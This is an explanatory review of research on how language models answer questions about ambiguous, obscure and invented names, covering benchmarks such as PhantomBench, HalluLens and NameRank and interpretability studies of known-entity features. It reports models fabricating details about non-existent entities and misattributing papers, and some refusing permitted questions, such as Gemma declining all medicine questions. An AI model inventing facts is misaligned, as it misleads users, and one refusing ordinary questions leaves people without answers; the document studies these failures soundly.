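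These errors could create a gap even if names had no effect on the models. Suppose a researcher called Wei Zhang has 800 citations but OpenAlex shows 8,000. In Li's sample, average recognition was 24 per cent for people with 500 to 999 citations and 52 per cent for people with 5,000 to 9,999. If 24 per cent of models recognise Zhang, that is average for Zhang's true citation count but less than half the average for the count in OpenAlex. The difference is about the size of the gap Li reports, although Li doesn't say how many records in the comparison had this problem.

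The gap may also look smaller because Li excluded the people most likely to be confused with a namesake. Before testing any models, Li removed researchers with two-character Chinese names or single initials if several researchers shared the name. A later check found 59 more researchers with a fairly well-cited namesake at another institution, but the recognition analysis still includes all 345 people. Li also replaced 16 names in the most obscure group because no computer scientist with that name existed and the OpenAlex profiles belonged to people such as chemists and radiologists.

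Li's main example of a shared name outside East Asia is Eric Mitchell, who led the work on direct preference optimisation, a popular training method, and shares his name with a film director. Mitchell has about 15,000 citations on Google Scholar, and 57 per cent of models recognised him. Li considers this low for the creator of a well-known method, but it is close to the 59 per cent average for researchers with over 10,000 citations. The third person Li checked, Dan Suciu, has a fairly distinctive name and about 24,000 citations, but only 18 per cent of models recognised him.

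An unusual name can also cause problems, because even a unique spelling does not guarantee that a model will recognise the word as a name. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected over 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of something else, such as a place, company or mineral. They put the names into short passages and asked 12 models to find the personal information. The models found 20 to 40 per cent fewer of these names than of popular American first names. This tests whether a model recognises that a word is someone's name, not whether it knows anything about the person.

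### Thinner English text as a rival explanation

Researchers with common East Asian names may also have less written about them in English. Li and Shi found that average recognition was 64 per cent for computer science faculty in the United States, 33 per cent for those in China and 26 per cent for those in India. They attribute the gap to American research being discussed more in English, in tutorials, newsletters and podcasts as well as papers.

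The comparison between countries is weak evidence for this. The American figure comes from 206 people, the Chinese figure from eight, and the Indian figure from fewer than eight. Li and Shi also didn't match the countries by citations. Hong Kong's average was 59 per cent, close to the American figure, although many academics there have Chinese names. That would favour the explanation based on English text if the sample were larger than eight people.

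Comparisons between American universities are more useful because differences in names are less likely to explain the results. On average, models recognised 79 per cent of computer science faculty at MIT and 76 per cent at Berkeley. When Li and Shi compared people with similar numbers of citations, models still recognised a larger share of faculty at these two universities than at the University of California's San Diego and Irvine campuses. So recognition probably depends on something besides names and citations. That could be the amount of English text, which Li and Shi didn't measure directly, but working at a famous university might also make someone's achievements easier to guess or more likely to appear in the press.

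The language of the question made little difference. Li and Shi asked models about 240 entities in Chinese as well as English, and no group's average recognition changed by more than 4 percentage points. Models recognised a few little-known people more often in Chinese. For example, recognition of Lin Yankai, a medallist in a Chinese programming contest, rose from 6 to 17 per cent. In general, though, models didn't seem to hold many facts about Chinese researchers that they could recall only in Chinese.

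In another test, Li and Shi asked about all 103 medallists from the same contest in 2009. They gave the year, the person's school, and the name in both Latin letters and Chinese characters, which distinguish many names that look identical in Latin letters. Even so, average recognition was only 10 per cent for gold medallists and 2 to 3 per cent for the others. Most of these people probably went unrecognised because there was too little text about them, rather than because they had too many namesakes.

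News events provide a rare test of nearly identical names. Of the 258 events that Li and Shi asked about, 106 belonged to a series, such as an election or tournament, in which the titles differ only by year or edition. Models recognised these events about as often as one-off events, with an estimated difference of 0.6 percentage points (standard error 1.9) after adjustment for how many people had read the Wikipedia article. Sharing most of a name therefore seems to do little harm when the question identifies the specific event. People with the same name are harder to tell apart because ordinary text includes nothing like a year to distinguish one Wei Zhang from another.

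Both explanations are plausible, and both can affect the same person. To separate them, researchers could compare people with common and uncommon names in the same department, check their publications by hand, and count how many wrong answers describe a namesake. Li's twofold gap shows that models are worse at answering questions about one group of people than another, but until someone does this comparison, we won't know how much of the difference comes from their names.

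### When the question gives only a name

Every NameRank question describes the entity as well as naming it, so NameRank doesn't measure how well models answer when someone types only a name. Wei Zhang could score highly because all 36 models know the mathematician Wei Zhang at MIT, but a person who asked only about "Wei Zhang" might get a biography of someone else.

Some indirect evidence comes from the details that Li added to questions with ambiguous names, which made up about 12 per cent of the Wikidata questions at the three most obscure levels. For example, there are maritime museums in Jakarta, San Diego and Greenwich, and there is a St. Lawrence University in Kampala as well as the better-known one in New York. Li then retested the reference models on the revised questions.

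The added details made many questions easier. About 30 per cent of the candidates for the most obscure level belonged two levels lower, where an open model with a trillion weights could answer them. At least some questions that seemed to ask about facts too rare for any model may therefore have been hard because the name was unclear. But a detail can also make an answer easier to guess. For example, a date of 1522 narrows down who made a painting, even if the painting wasn't in the model's training data.

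### Which bearer a model chooses

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested how six models interpreted 49 names, including Jaguar, Apple, Amazon and Boeing, that could each refer to a company or to something else. They first checked that every model could describe both meanings, so a wrong interpretation couldn't be due to a model not knowing the right meaning.

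They then found each model's preferred reading by asking it to sort a list of names into groups. If it put Jaguar with Puma and Lynx as animals, the animal was its preferred reading. Finally, they asked it for a property that should indicate the intended meaning, such as a founding year for a company or a date of birth for a person. They scored only whether the model chose the right meaning, not whether the fact it gave was correct.

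| Intended meaning | Name and property only | Type also stated, as in "company Apple" |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reading | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| Other reading | 74.5% | 85.1% |

Models chose the right meaning 11 percentage points less often when it wasn't the one they preferred. Stating the entity's type helped in both cases, but it didn't always override the model's preference. When asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", the open model Mixtral replied that Boeing is a company. Larger models did better overall. When the type wasn't stated, GPT-4o correctly chose the meaning it didn't prefer 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 63.3 per cent for the much smaller Gemma.

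Models generally favoured the more popular meaning of a name. The page for Amazon the company had over 38 million views, and every model failed to give the mythological Amazon's gender unless the question stated the type. For Tesla and Disney, the person was more popular than the company, and models tended to give the person's date of birth correctly. These results support the idea that models favour the meaning that is most common in their training text, but don't prove it, because page views are only a proxy for that text.

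These results come from a small set of names and from models that are now old. Some questions were also less clear than the researchers intended. For example, a question about a Jaguar's speed could refer to the car as well as the animal. Even so, most were easier than a question about the Institute for Soil and Water Research. Asking for a date of birth rules out a company, but a founding year could belong to either the small institute in Harrowmere or the large state laboratory abroad. Sedova and colleagues also chose names whose two meanings all the models knew, whereas a model might not know about the institute in Harrowmere.

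### Whether fame decides the choice

If models are simply biased toward famous entities, they should make more mistakes when a wrong answer is more famous than the right one. Two studies from 2026 seem to have conflicting results on whether this happens.

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote several versions of each multiple-choice question, changing only the three wrong options. In the "popular trap" version, every wrong option had more Wikipedia page views than the right answer. On one set of questions, the open model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose one of the two most popular options 66 per cent of the time.

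Some of the evidence that models strongly favour famous entities is a consequence of this design. The researchers report a correlation of −0.89 between choosing a popular option and being right. But when the right answer is always the least popular option, choosing at random also produces a strongly negative correlation, about −0.77 if popularity is ranked within each question. When models chose wrongly on questions they could answer without options, they picked a more popular option 99.8 per cent of the time, but every wrong option in the trap was more popular than the right answer.

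The 66 per cent figure is better evidence. DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered 31 per cent of the trap questions correctly. If it had divided its wrong answers evenly among the three wrong options, the two most popular would have received two-thirds of them, or 46 per cent of all its answers. The actual figure was 20 points higher.

However, this preference hardly affected how often the small open models were right. DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered 31.2 per cent of questions correctly when the wrong options were chosen at random and 31.1 per cent when they were popular. Gemma-2-9B improved from 29.3 per cent with random options to 33.6 per cent with popular ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous options were easier to rule out because they were less relevant to the question. If so, popularity may have affected which wrong option a model chose more than how often it answered incorrectly.

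Stronger models were less accurate when the wrong options were more popular than the right answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 67.3 per cent when all the wrong options were less popular to 58.7 per cent when all were more popular, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 64.6 to 55.4 per cent. The questions and right answers were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the wrong options, although they may have differed in more than popularity.

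*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for scientists. The researchers wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. They gave eight model configurations the two names and asked which scientist the description fitted. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 per cent. When the researchers also supplied both scientists' profiles, no error rate exceeded 3.4 per cent, so the models could usually compare the two people once they had the facts.

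All eight configurations made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 17.4 per cent of the time in those cases and 34.2 per cent otherwise. Missing facts explain only some of the errors, because in 61 per cent of this configuration's mistakes, the model had correctly answered separate questions about both scientists. The researchers conclude that models follow particular associations, such as one between a scientist and an award, rather than fame in general.

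Judging by the design, fame may have helped for a simpler reason. The decisive fact always ruled out the wrong scientist, and models have learned more about famous people. Given a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, a model can easily exclude Einstein, but it would have more trouble excluding an obscure physicist whose work it has learned little about. In the multiple-choice questions, having learned a lot about a famous wrong option needn't help in this way.

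A third study, *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025), asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. It selected pairs so that the more popular entity was the right answer exactly half the time, and so that popularity was unrelated to the order of the names or to whether the model knew the relevant numbers. A model therefore could not appear knowledgeable just by choosing the more popular entity.

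| Study | Choice | Effect of fame |
|---|---|---|
| Abdallah and colleagues | Right answer or three more popular wrong ones | Lower accuracy in stronger models, little change in small open ones |
| *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* | Two similar scientists, one ruled out by a fact | Fewer errors when the wrong scientist is more famous |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Two entities compared by a number | Slightly higher accuracy when the right entity is more famous |

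In the balanced pairs, models were about 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to be right when the correct entity was the more popular one. That could mean an accuracy of 55 or 62 per cent instead of 50. The order of the names usually mattered more, and changing it nearly doubled the accuracy of one small model. Models therefore do tend to favour the more popular entity, but the effect is fairly small when separated from other clues, and having more information about that entity can outweigh it.

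In all three studies, the model had a separate name for each candidate, so none of them tested a choice between entities with the same name. Someone who asks about the Institute for Soil and Water Research gives the model one name and no list of candidates, so it may answer about the state laboratory without considering Harrowmere. Fame could have a larger effect in that case, as the overshadowing experiments also suggest.

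### Asking which entity someone means

A model could respond to an ambiguous name with a clarifying question instead of choosing a meaning, but it would first have to detect the ambiguity. Sedova and colleagues asked six models whether each name could mean anything other than one stated type. Only Llama 3 answered yes for all 49 names, though all six could describe both meanings. For every type except animals and fruits, the models acknowledged the ambiguity of at most 53 per cent of names on average.

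Acknowledging a second meaning when asked is easier than raising it unprompted, and the scoring in both 2026 surveys does not reward models for raising it. The reply "Which Wei Zhang do you mean?" scores the same as declining to answer because it contains no fact about Wei Zhang. That is reasonable for a test of memory, but a high score doesn't show how well a model handles an unclear question.

How much a clarifying question would help depends on how well the model recalls facts about each entity that shares the name. In the earlier example, 100 people ask about the founder. Seventy mean the state laboratory, 25 mean Harrowmere and five mean a third institute. The model's recall is again 90 per cent for the laboratory and 20 per cent for Harrowmere, and we assume it is also 20 per cent for the third institute.

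| Model's approach | Right answers with this memory | Right answers with perfect memory |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer about the laboratory | 63 | 70 |
| Ask which institute, then answer | 69 | 100 |

With perfect memory, a clarifying question gets 30 more people the right answer. With the weaker memory, it helps only six more, and all 100 have to reply to it. The other 24 people who mean one of the smaller institutes no longer get the laboratory founder's name. Whether they are better off depends on whether the model's next answer is "I don't know" or a made-up name.

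## Testing models on invented names

Any specific claim about an entity that doesn't exist is a fabrication, so researchers who test models on invented names only have to check whether the model declined to answer.

Invented names also help to separate the two causes of error. If nothing real has the name, the training data contains no text about the entity, and the model can't confuse it with a namesake. The results are therefore more relevant to the Tavrinmoor Institute, which has a distinctive name and little written about it, than to the institute in Harrowmere, which shares its name with a large laboratory. This assumes that nothing real has the name and that the name doesn't reveal the answer, both of which are hard to guarantee.

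### Assembling names that nobody has used

PhantomBench, the collection by Jung and Gonen, contains 62,411 invented items. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", which a program made by blending "enteric" with "macromolecule" and replacing "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with the result. The other 25,510 are entities, mostly events such as festivals, conferences, elections and accidents.

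To invent entities, the researchers collected real names in each category and counted how often each sequence of two or three words appeared. They used frequent sequences as patterns, such as "Methods in" for conferences and "Battle for" for historical events. They used rarer words and phrases, such as "Wagner" and "Intelligent Human", as the specific parts of names. A program then attached randomly chosen specific parts to each pattern, producing names such as "Battle for Wagner" and "Methods in Intelligent Human".

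Next, the researchers searched for each name in the 2.3 trillion tokens of Dolma, the text collection used to train the OLMo models. They tried four styles of capitalisation and discarded any name that occurred even once.

This check can miss real events. Dolma's text ends in 2023, so the name of a festival founded in 2024 would pass, as would the name of an event too small to be mentioned in it. Random combinations probably don't match real events very often, though, so this is a minor problem.

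A bigger limitation is that the check removes the kind of name that causes most confusion. "Institute for Soil and Water Research" would fail it, because pages about the state laboratory contain that exact phrase. PhantomBench therefore can't test what a model does when several entities share a name.

### Asking whether something exists or what it is

Jung and Gonen asked four kinds of question about each item: whether it exists, what it is, when it happened or began, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified a response as declining to answer if the tested model expressed doubt, asked for more context or suggested that the user meant something else. The fabrication rate is the share of responses that did not decline.

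Six open models with 7 to 12 billion weights answered questions about the whole collection. Their fabrication rate averaged 16.2 per cent on questions about whether an item exists and 33.4 per cent on questions about what it is. Without Gemma 3, the averages fall to about 10 and 23 per cent.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
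| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |

Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to fabricate when a question assumes that the item exists. But "What is it?" and "When did it happen?" both assume this, and all six models fabricated less when asked for a date, so the assumption can't be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 even fabricated dates less often than it accepted that an item existed. Jung and Gonen also note that a date is a narrow kind of answer, whereas many descriptions of a conference would sound plausible. A model can build such a description from the conference's name alone.

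The fabrication rate also varied with the kind of entity. When asked what an item was, the six models made up an answer 42 per cent of the time on average for festivals and 25 per cent for elections. This may be because small festivals are numerous and can have almost any name, so an unfamiliar one is more plausible.

Someone who wants to know about an obscure institute might first ask whether it exists. In PhantomBench the right answer is always "no", but in real life it isn't. A model that doesn't recognise the Tavrinmoor Institute can truthfully say so, but it is wrong if it says the institute doesn't exist. PhantomBench gives full marks for both responses.

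A response that declines to answer can still contain fabrications. The researchers read 64 such responses and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of these included something false or non-existent. When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented, but added, apparently without basis, that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

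### Larger models and reasoning models

Bigger models weren't reliably better at declining to answer. On a sample of 1,200 invented entities, the average fabrication rate across the four questions fell from 27 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model, with 1.7 billion weights, to 10 per cent for the one with 14 billion, then rose to 27 per cent for the one with 32 billion. In the Llama 3 family, the average was 5 per cent at 8 billion weights and 21 per cent at 70 billion. The larger Llama model made up a location 36 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the smaller one.

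Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did even worse on most questions. When asked whether invented entities existed, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, on its low reasoning setting, usually rejected them, accepting them only 4.7 per cent of the time. But when asked where the same entities were or took place, it fabricated an answer 80.4 per cent of the time.

It's less clear that reasoning caused this, because Jung and Gonen didn't compare a model with and without reasoning, and GPT-OSS differs from the other models in many other ways. On the medium setting, it fabricated less about locations, in 67.5 per cent of finished answers, but it finished only 51.5 per cent of its answers before running out of tokens. The true rate could be anywhere from 35 to 83 per cent, depending on how the unfinished answers would have ended.

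Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable model tested, doesn't fit the general pattern. It wrongly accepted 29 per cent of the invented entities as real, but only 3 per cent of the invented terms. Asking it whether an entity existed was no safer than asking what the entity was.

### Why tests must include real names

A model could score perfectly on invented names by declining every question. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested the same 13 models on invented names and on real Wikipedia subjects. Comparing the two results shows how much of a good score on invented names comes from a general reluctance to answer.

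The researchers invented names in two ways. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they mixed words from real names to make names like "Penapis lusitanica", then checked them against a database. For businesses, events and products, they used language models to brainstorm names, such as a bookshop in Hong Kong called Storyhouse. Models often identified names they had generated themselves as invented, so the researchers had two models propose names and a third combine them. They then searched the web to confirm that nothing by that name existed.

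The table gives the share of invented names that some of the models treated as real, along with their results on 5,000 short questions written from Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Accepted mixed names | Accepted brainstormed names | Declined Wikipedia questions | Answered them correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7% | 7.3% | 52.0% | 30.1% |
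| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% | 52.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% | 7.8% | 17.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest overall fabrication rate of the six models in PhantomBench, at 7.3 per cent. That rate looks much less impressive because, in Bang and colleagues' results, the model also declined 83 per cent of questions about real subjects. Jung and Gonen noticed the same tendency in their own data, where the three models that declined most often on invented items also tended to decline more often on common real ones.

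Some models distinguish real names from invented ones better than others. Llama 3.1 405B accepted fewer invented names than the 8B model and declined fewer questions about real names. GPT-4o and Mistral 7B both rarely declined questions about real names, but Mistral accepted about four times as many of the brainstormed names.

The two 70B models are the same size, but the newer one accepted many more invented names and declined far fewer real questions, so the difference must come from training. This comparison and the experiments on teaching models to decline both show that training a model to decline can remove right answers along with wrong ones.

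Bang and colleagues count every refusal to answer a Wikipedia question as a false refusal, because the answer was probably in the training data. That is too strict, because a model can fail to learn a fact that was in its training data. Llama 3.1 8B may not have known the answers to some of the questions it refused. To find out, the researchers would have needed to test what the model could recall when it had to answer.

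All 13 models accepted mixed names more often than brainstormed ones. The mixed name "Penapis lusitanica" has the form of a scientific name and uses parts of real ones, so a model might infer what sort of animal it would be. Thousands of real species have equally obscure names. Claude 3 described the invented "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant from Mexico, then warned that this was all it could confidently provide.

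A model can also score low for reasons unrelated to recognising unfamiliar names. The Gemma models gave no information about the invented medicines because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented.

### Claims to recognise invented people

The HalluLens models date from 2024. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested newer ones in October 2026. They asked three models whether they knew of a specific real person with a given name, and told them to answer "no" rather than guess if they didn't. The names were those of 995 widely known public figures and several sets of made-up controls. One control set contained unrelated names matched to the public figures by region and gender.

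| Model | Recognised public figures | Claimed to recognise unrelated made-up names |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 19.9% |

If half the names were famous and half made up, Claude would be right about 94 per cent of the time, GPT about 92 per cent and Gemini about 89 per cent. Claude's greater caution would make it slightly more accurate overall, but it would miss a few celebrities. It would probably miss lesser-known people more often, but this study didn't include them.

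The rates for made-up names are best treated as upper limits on false recognition. To exclude notable people, Wang and Song rejected a name only if someone in Wikidata had it and that person's entry linked to at least ten pages on Wikipedia and related sites. A footballer with articles in six languages could therefore share one of the "made-up" names, and a model that recognised the footballer would be right. Combining ordinary first names and surnames can easily produce names that real people have. The paper doesn't report which people the models associated with the names, so readers can't tell how many claims of recognition were mistaken.

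The models falsely recognised made-up people whose names resembled a celebrity's less often than those with unrelated names. Gemini's rate was 18.5 per cent for people who shared a celebrity's first name and 11.0 per cent for those who shared a surname. The other two models followed the same pattern.

The results were different for names one letter away from a celebrity's. The researchers gave the models a separate place to mention any known person with a similar name, and the models identified the celebrity for 66 to 95 per cent of these names. This is helpful if the user has made a typing error, but it could be a nuisance for a little-known researcher whose real name is one letter away from a film star's.

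Li and Shi saw much less false recognition than Wang and Song did, using a different kind of test and invented names for which web searches had found no real people. They showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro two names at a time and asked which they recognised better. In 684 pairs of one invented name and one that the model knew, a model preferred the invented name only once. When both names were invented, the models answered "neither" at least 95 per cent of the time. Stricter checking of the names may explain part of the difference between the studies, but the models were also different, and it's easier to spot an unfamiliar name next to a familiar one.

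### Guessing from a descriptive title

Li and Shi also tested invented entities in NameRank, their survey of 36 models. These included 41 made-up people, tools and other things, which scored about 1 per cent on average, and four made-up academic papers, which scored 6 per cent.

One invented paper's title began "Curriculum Distillation Under Label Scarcity". Anyone who works on machine learning could guess its subject and where it might appear, and some of the models' guesses were plausible enough that the judge credited them as knowledge. Li and Shi therefore subtract 6 points from the scores for real papers where they need to compare them. That 6 per cent comes from only about nine of 144 answers, given by 36 models on four titles, so the right correction could easily be twice as large or close to zero.

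Descriptive names can distort both kinds of test. In NameRank, they can get a model credit for recognising something it has never seen. PhantomBench counts it as fabrication when a model calls an invented conference on digital technology "a conference about digital technology", although the description adds little to the name.

In NameRank, an invented biography scores zero, as does declining to answer. The 1 per cent for people and tools therefore shows that the judge rarely mistakes fabrication for knowledge, but not how often models fabricate.

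### Whether invented names can stand in for rare ones

Invented names are useful for studying small institutes only if models treat them much like real but obscure names. To test this, Jung and Gonen compared invented items with rare real ones (at most 15 matches in Dolma) and common real ones (at least 500). Eight models answered the four questions about terms and entities in each group, which gave 64 rates of declining to answer per group.

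The rates for invented items correlated at 0.755 with those for rare items and at 0.322 with those for common ones, so they account for about 57 per cent of the variation in the rates for rare items but only about 10 per cent for common items. Models also declined in similar ways for invented and rare items, for example by expressing uncertainty. With common items, they more often accepted that the thing existed but said it had no particular date or place.

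This is decent evidence that a model that often declines on invented names will also often decline on rare ones. But a correlation doesn't show that the two rates are equal. If every model declined 30 percentage points more often on invented names than on rare ones, the correlation would be perfect, but using the rate for invented names to estimate the rate for rare ones would give a figure 30 points too high.

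The comparison measures how often models decline to answer, not how often their answers are right. Any answer about an invented festival must be fabricated, but an answer about a real festival with 15 matches in Dolma may be right. Two models that decline equally often could differ greatly in the share of their answers that are right, and tests on invented names can't measure this difference.

The invented names also seemed less specific than real ones. Two people rated a sample of 60 entities for specificity on a five-point scale, and the invented entities averaged 2.6, compared with 3.6 for the rare real ones. "Methods in Intelligent Human", for example, reads like a fragment of a longer title. The real names also seemed more plausible (4.3 versus 3.7), but that difference could be due to chance in such a small sample.

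Invented names could bias the results in either direction. An odd name may be easier to reject, which would make models look more careful than they are with real names. A generic name makes it easier for a model to make up an answer, which would make models look less careful. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions about invented names at several levels of specificity, from "Tavrinmoor Institute" to "Institute for Coastal and River Studies".

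### How often current models guess

Most up-to-date figures on guessing come from questions about real subjects. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version that the testing company launched in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It reports two measures besides accuracy:

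hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and wrong 10 per cent has a rate of 100 per cent because it never declines to answer, while a model that is right only 10 per cent of the time and declines to answer the rest has a rate of zero.

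At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent and Command A+ at 14 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, but its hallucination rate was not among the three lowest. Its net score was 46, so it must have answered 22 per cent of the questions wrongly, or about 69 per cent of those it didn't get right.

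By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11 per cent imply that it got about 59 per cent of questions right and 5 per cent wrong. It declined more often than Fable 5.1, which gave about nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Fable is therefore the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. A ranking by accuracy alone would put Fable first however harmful wrong answers were, which is the problem with grading that Kalai and colleagues describe.

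Claude Fable 5, the predecessor to Fable 5.1, had similar results. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it ranked first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the correct one.

The best models seem to be getting better at declining to answer. In April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 17 per cent, for Grok 4.20. The later figure of 4 per cent comes from a different version of the test, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But the rate ignores right answers, so removing easy questions should have little effect on it, and the fall is probably mostly real.

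These rates don't directly predict how a model would respond to an invented name or a tiny institute. The questions cover specialist subjects and have true answers, and the scoring doesn't separate fabrications from other errors.

System cards, which describe the tests a developer ran on a new model, sometimes include questions based on a false premise, which are closer to questions about an invented name. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model handled 80 per cent of these questions honestly, compared with 76 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Between the two models, the share of right answers on a set of hard factual questions rose much more, from about 41 to 60 per cent. The newer model had learned many more facts but was only slightly better at objecting when a question assumed something false.

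## Whether models can tell that a name is unfamiliar

A model that declines questions about invented names but answers questions about famous ones must somehow distinguish the two. Researchers have found this distinction in the numbers a model computes as it reads a name, often even in models that then invent an answer. But this distinction mostly reflects whether the name is familiar, and a model can be familiar with a name without having learned the fact needed to answer the question.

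### Directions for known and unknown entities

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with many dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognisable properties of the text, such as a positive tone.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for directions in a model's activations that show whether the model knows an entity. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Training penalises the use of many directions at once, so each direction tends to become active only for one kind of text.

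The researchers asked two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each direction:

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

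For example, a direction active for 80 per cent of known players and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 75 percentage points for players. To find directions for unknown entities, the researchers instead subtracted the percentage for known entities from the percentage for unknown ones. They wanted directions that worked for all four kinds of entity, so they ranked each direction by its lowest score across the four.

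The best directions were in the middle layers. One was active for the basketball player LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for an invented player called Wilson Brown and an invented film called *20 Angry Men*. The directions for unknown entities were also active more often for the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, had similar directions.

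This method makes the two groups easier to separate because it leaves out any entity about which the model got exactly one fact right. Many rare entities may be excluded for this reason. For example, if a model correctly answered what the Harrowmere institute studies, but not who founded it or when, the institute would be in neither the "known" nor the "unknown" group.

### Changing the signal changes the answer

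A direction could be active for unknown names without having any effect on what the model writes. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues changed the activations while the model was processing a question, a technique called steering:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

Here α sets the strength of the change. Adding the direction for unknown entities made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the direction for known entities made the model decline slightly less often, and it once invented details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

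These changes were about twice the size of the activations themselves, so the model was operating well outside its normal range. The result shows that the direction can make a model decline, but not how much it contributes to ordinary answers. Removing the direction is a better test of that contribution. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the direction for unknown entities, the model declined far less often.

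They also found a likely reason for the effect. When Gemma recalls a fact, its early layers combine the words of a name at the name's last token. In later layers, components called attention heads copy facts from that token to the place where the answer begins. Some of these heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones, and steering the model towards "unknown" reduced their attention even when the name was famous. The signal therefore seems to affect both how much the model retrieves about an entity and whether it declines to answer.

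The researchers found these directions in the base model, before assistant training, but they also affected the chat model. Assistant training may therefore have taught the model to decline to answer based on a distinction it had already learned from predicting text.

### Declining as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to familiar and unfamiliar names. They broke the model's activations into features, which are similar to the directions Ferrando and colleagues found, and mapped which features strengthened or suppressed others.

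When the model continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". Batkin was unknown to the model, but a sentence like that usually ends with the name of a sport. When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

The difference came from a group of features that make the assistant say it can't answer. Features active in almost any user-assistant conversation switch this group on, so the assistant declines by default. A second group, for unfamiliar names, strengthens the first and also seems to be active by default whenever a name appears.

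To answer a question, the model has to suppress its default of declining. The name Michael Jordan activates features for facts about Jordan, which activate features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the features for declining, and the model answers "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin also contains "Michael", but it does not activate enough of these features to suppress the ones for declining.

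The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave odd replies such as "Underspecified".

The same mechanism can let through a false answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't co-write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined to name a paper.

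| Question | Does the name suppress declining? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Yes | Basketball |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | No | Declines |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | Names someone else's paper |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | No | Declines |

Some of the known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though less strongly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to name a paper. Recognising Karpathy's name was apparently enough to stop the model from declining, although it could not recall any of his papers. It then made a plausible guess from what it had learned about his field.

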